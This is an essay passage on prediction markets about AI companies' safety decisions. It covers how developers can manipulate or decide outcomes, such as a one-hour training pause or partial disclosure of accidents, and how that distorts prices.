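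Macey and Enriques call such contracts "corruption-prone" because a participant can influence the outcome instead of merely predicting it. During one earnings call, the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the whole list of words people had bet on. Macey and Enriques compare the problem to life insurance, where people can't legally insure a stranger's life because they would profit from the death. They want exchanges and regulators to keep such contracts off the market, especially those on small details that one person controls.

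Kalshi similarly gives a contract a higher risk score if one person or an "opaque group with broad discretion" decides the result, and it may refuse to list less important contracts with high scores. This protects traders, but it could also select against questions about how AI companies handle safety.

Metaculus has asked several such questions. One was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Forecasters gave this a 0.3% chance. The length of the pause didn't matter, as a play-money copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, makes clear. Any of the three companies could therefore have made the answer Yes by announcing a one-hour pause and carrying it out.

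Trading profit would be a weak motive for the company to do so. In an LMSR market with b = $1,000 and a price of 0.3%, someone certain of the outcome could win at most about $5,800. The publicity could be worth far more to the company. A few thousand dollars might tempt an employee with some say over a release date more than it would tempt the company.

A developer's control over events can also be useful, because the developer can act on a market's warning. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its employees had bet heavily against success. A senior manager told a company meeting about the bets and changed the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. A market on AI accidents could prompt a similar response, but its price would then be hard to interpret. Suppose the risk is 10% if managers do nothing and 2% if they fix the problem, and they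 act only when the price is above 5%. No price can then be accurate, because any price above 5% leads to a fix that lowers the risk to 2%, while a price of 5% or less leaves the risk at 10%. If managers act on the warning and no accident follows, outsiders may conclude that the bettors were wrong.

Control over disclosure is more dangerous for readers, because traders have no incentive to move the price back to the true risk. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer reports a serious accident, the true chance of an accident is 10%, and the developer would report only half of them. The contract is worth 5 cents. The apparent risk is halved, as it was when the developer bought No in its own market, but here an informed trader who pushed the price back to 10 cents would lose money on average.
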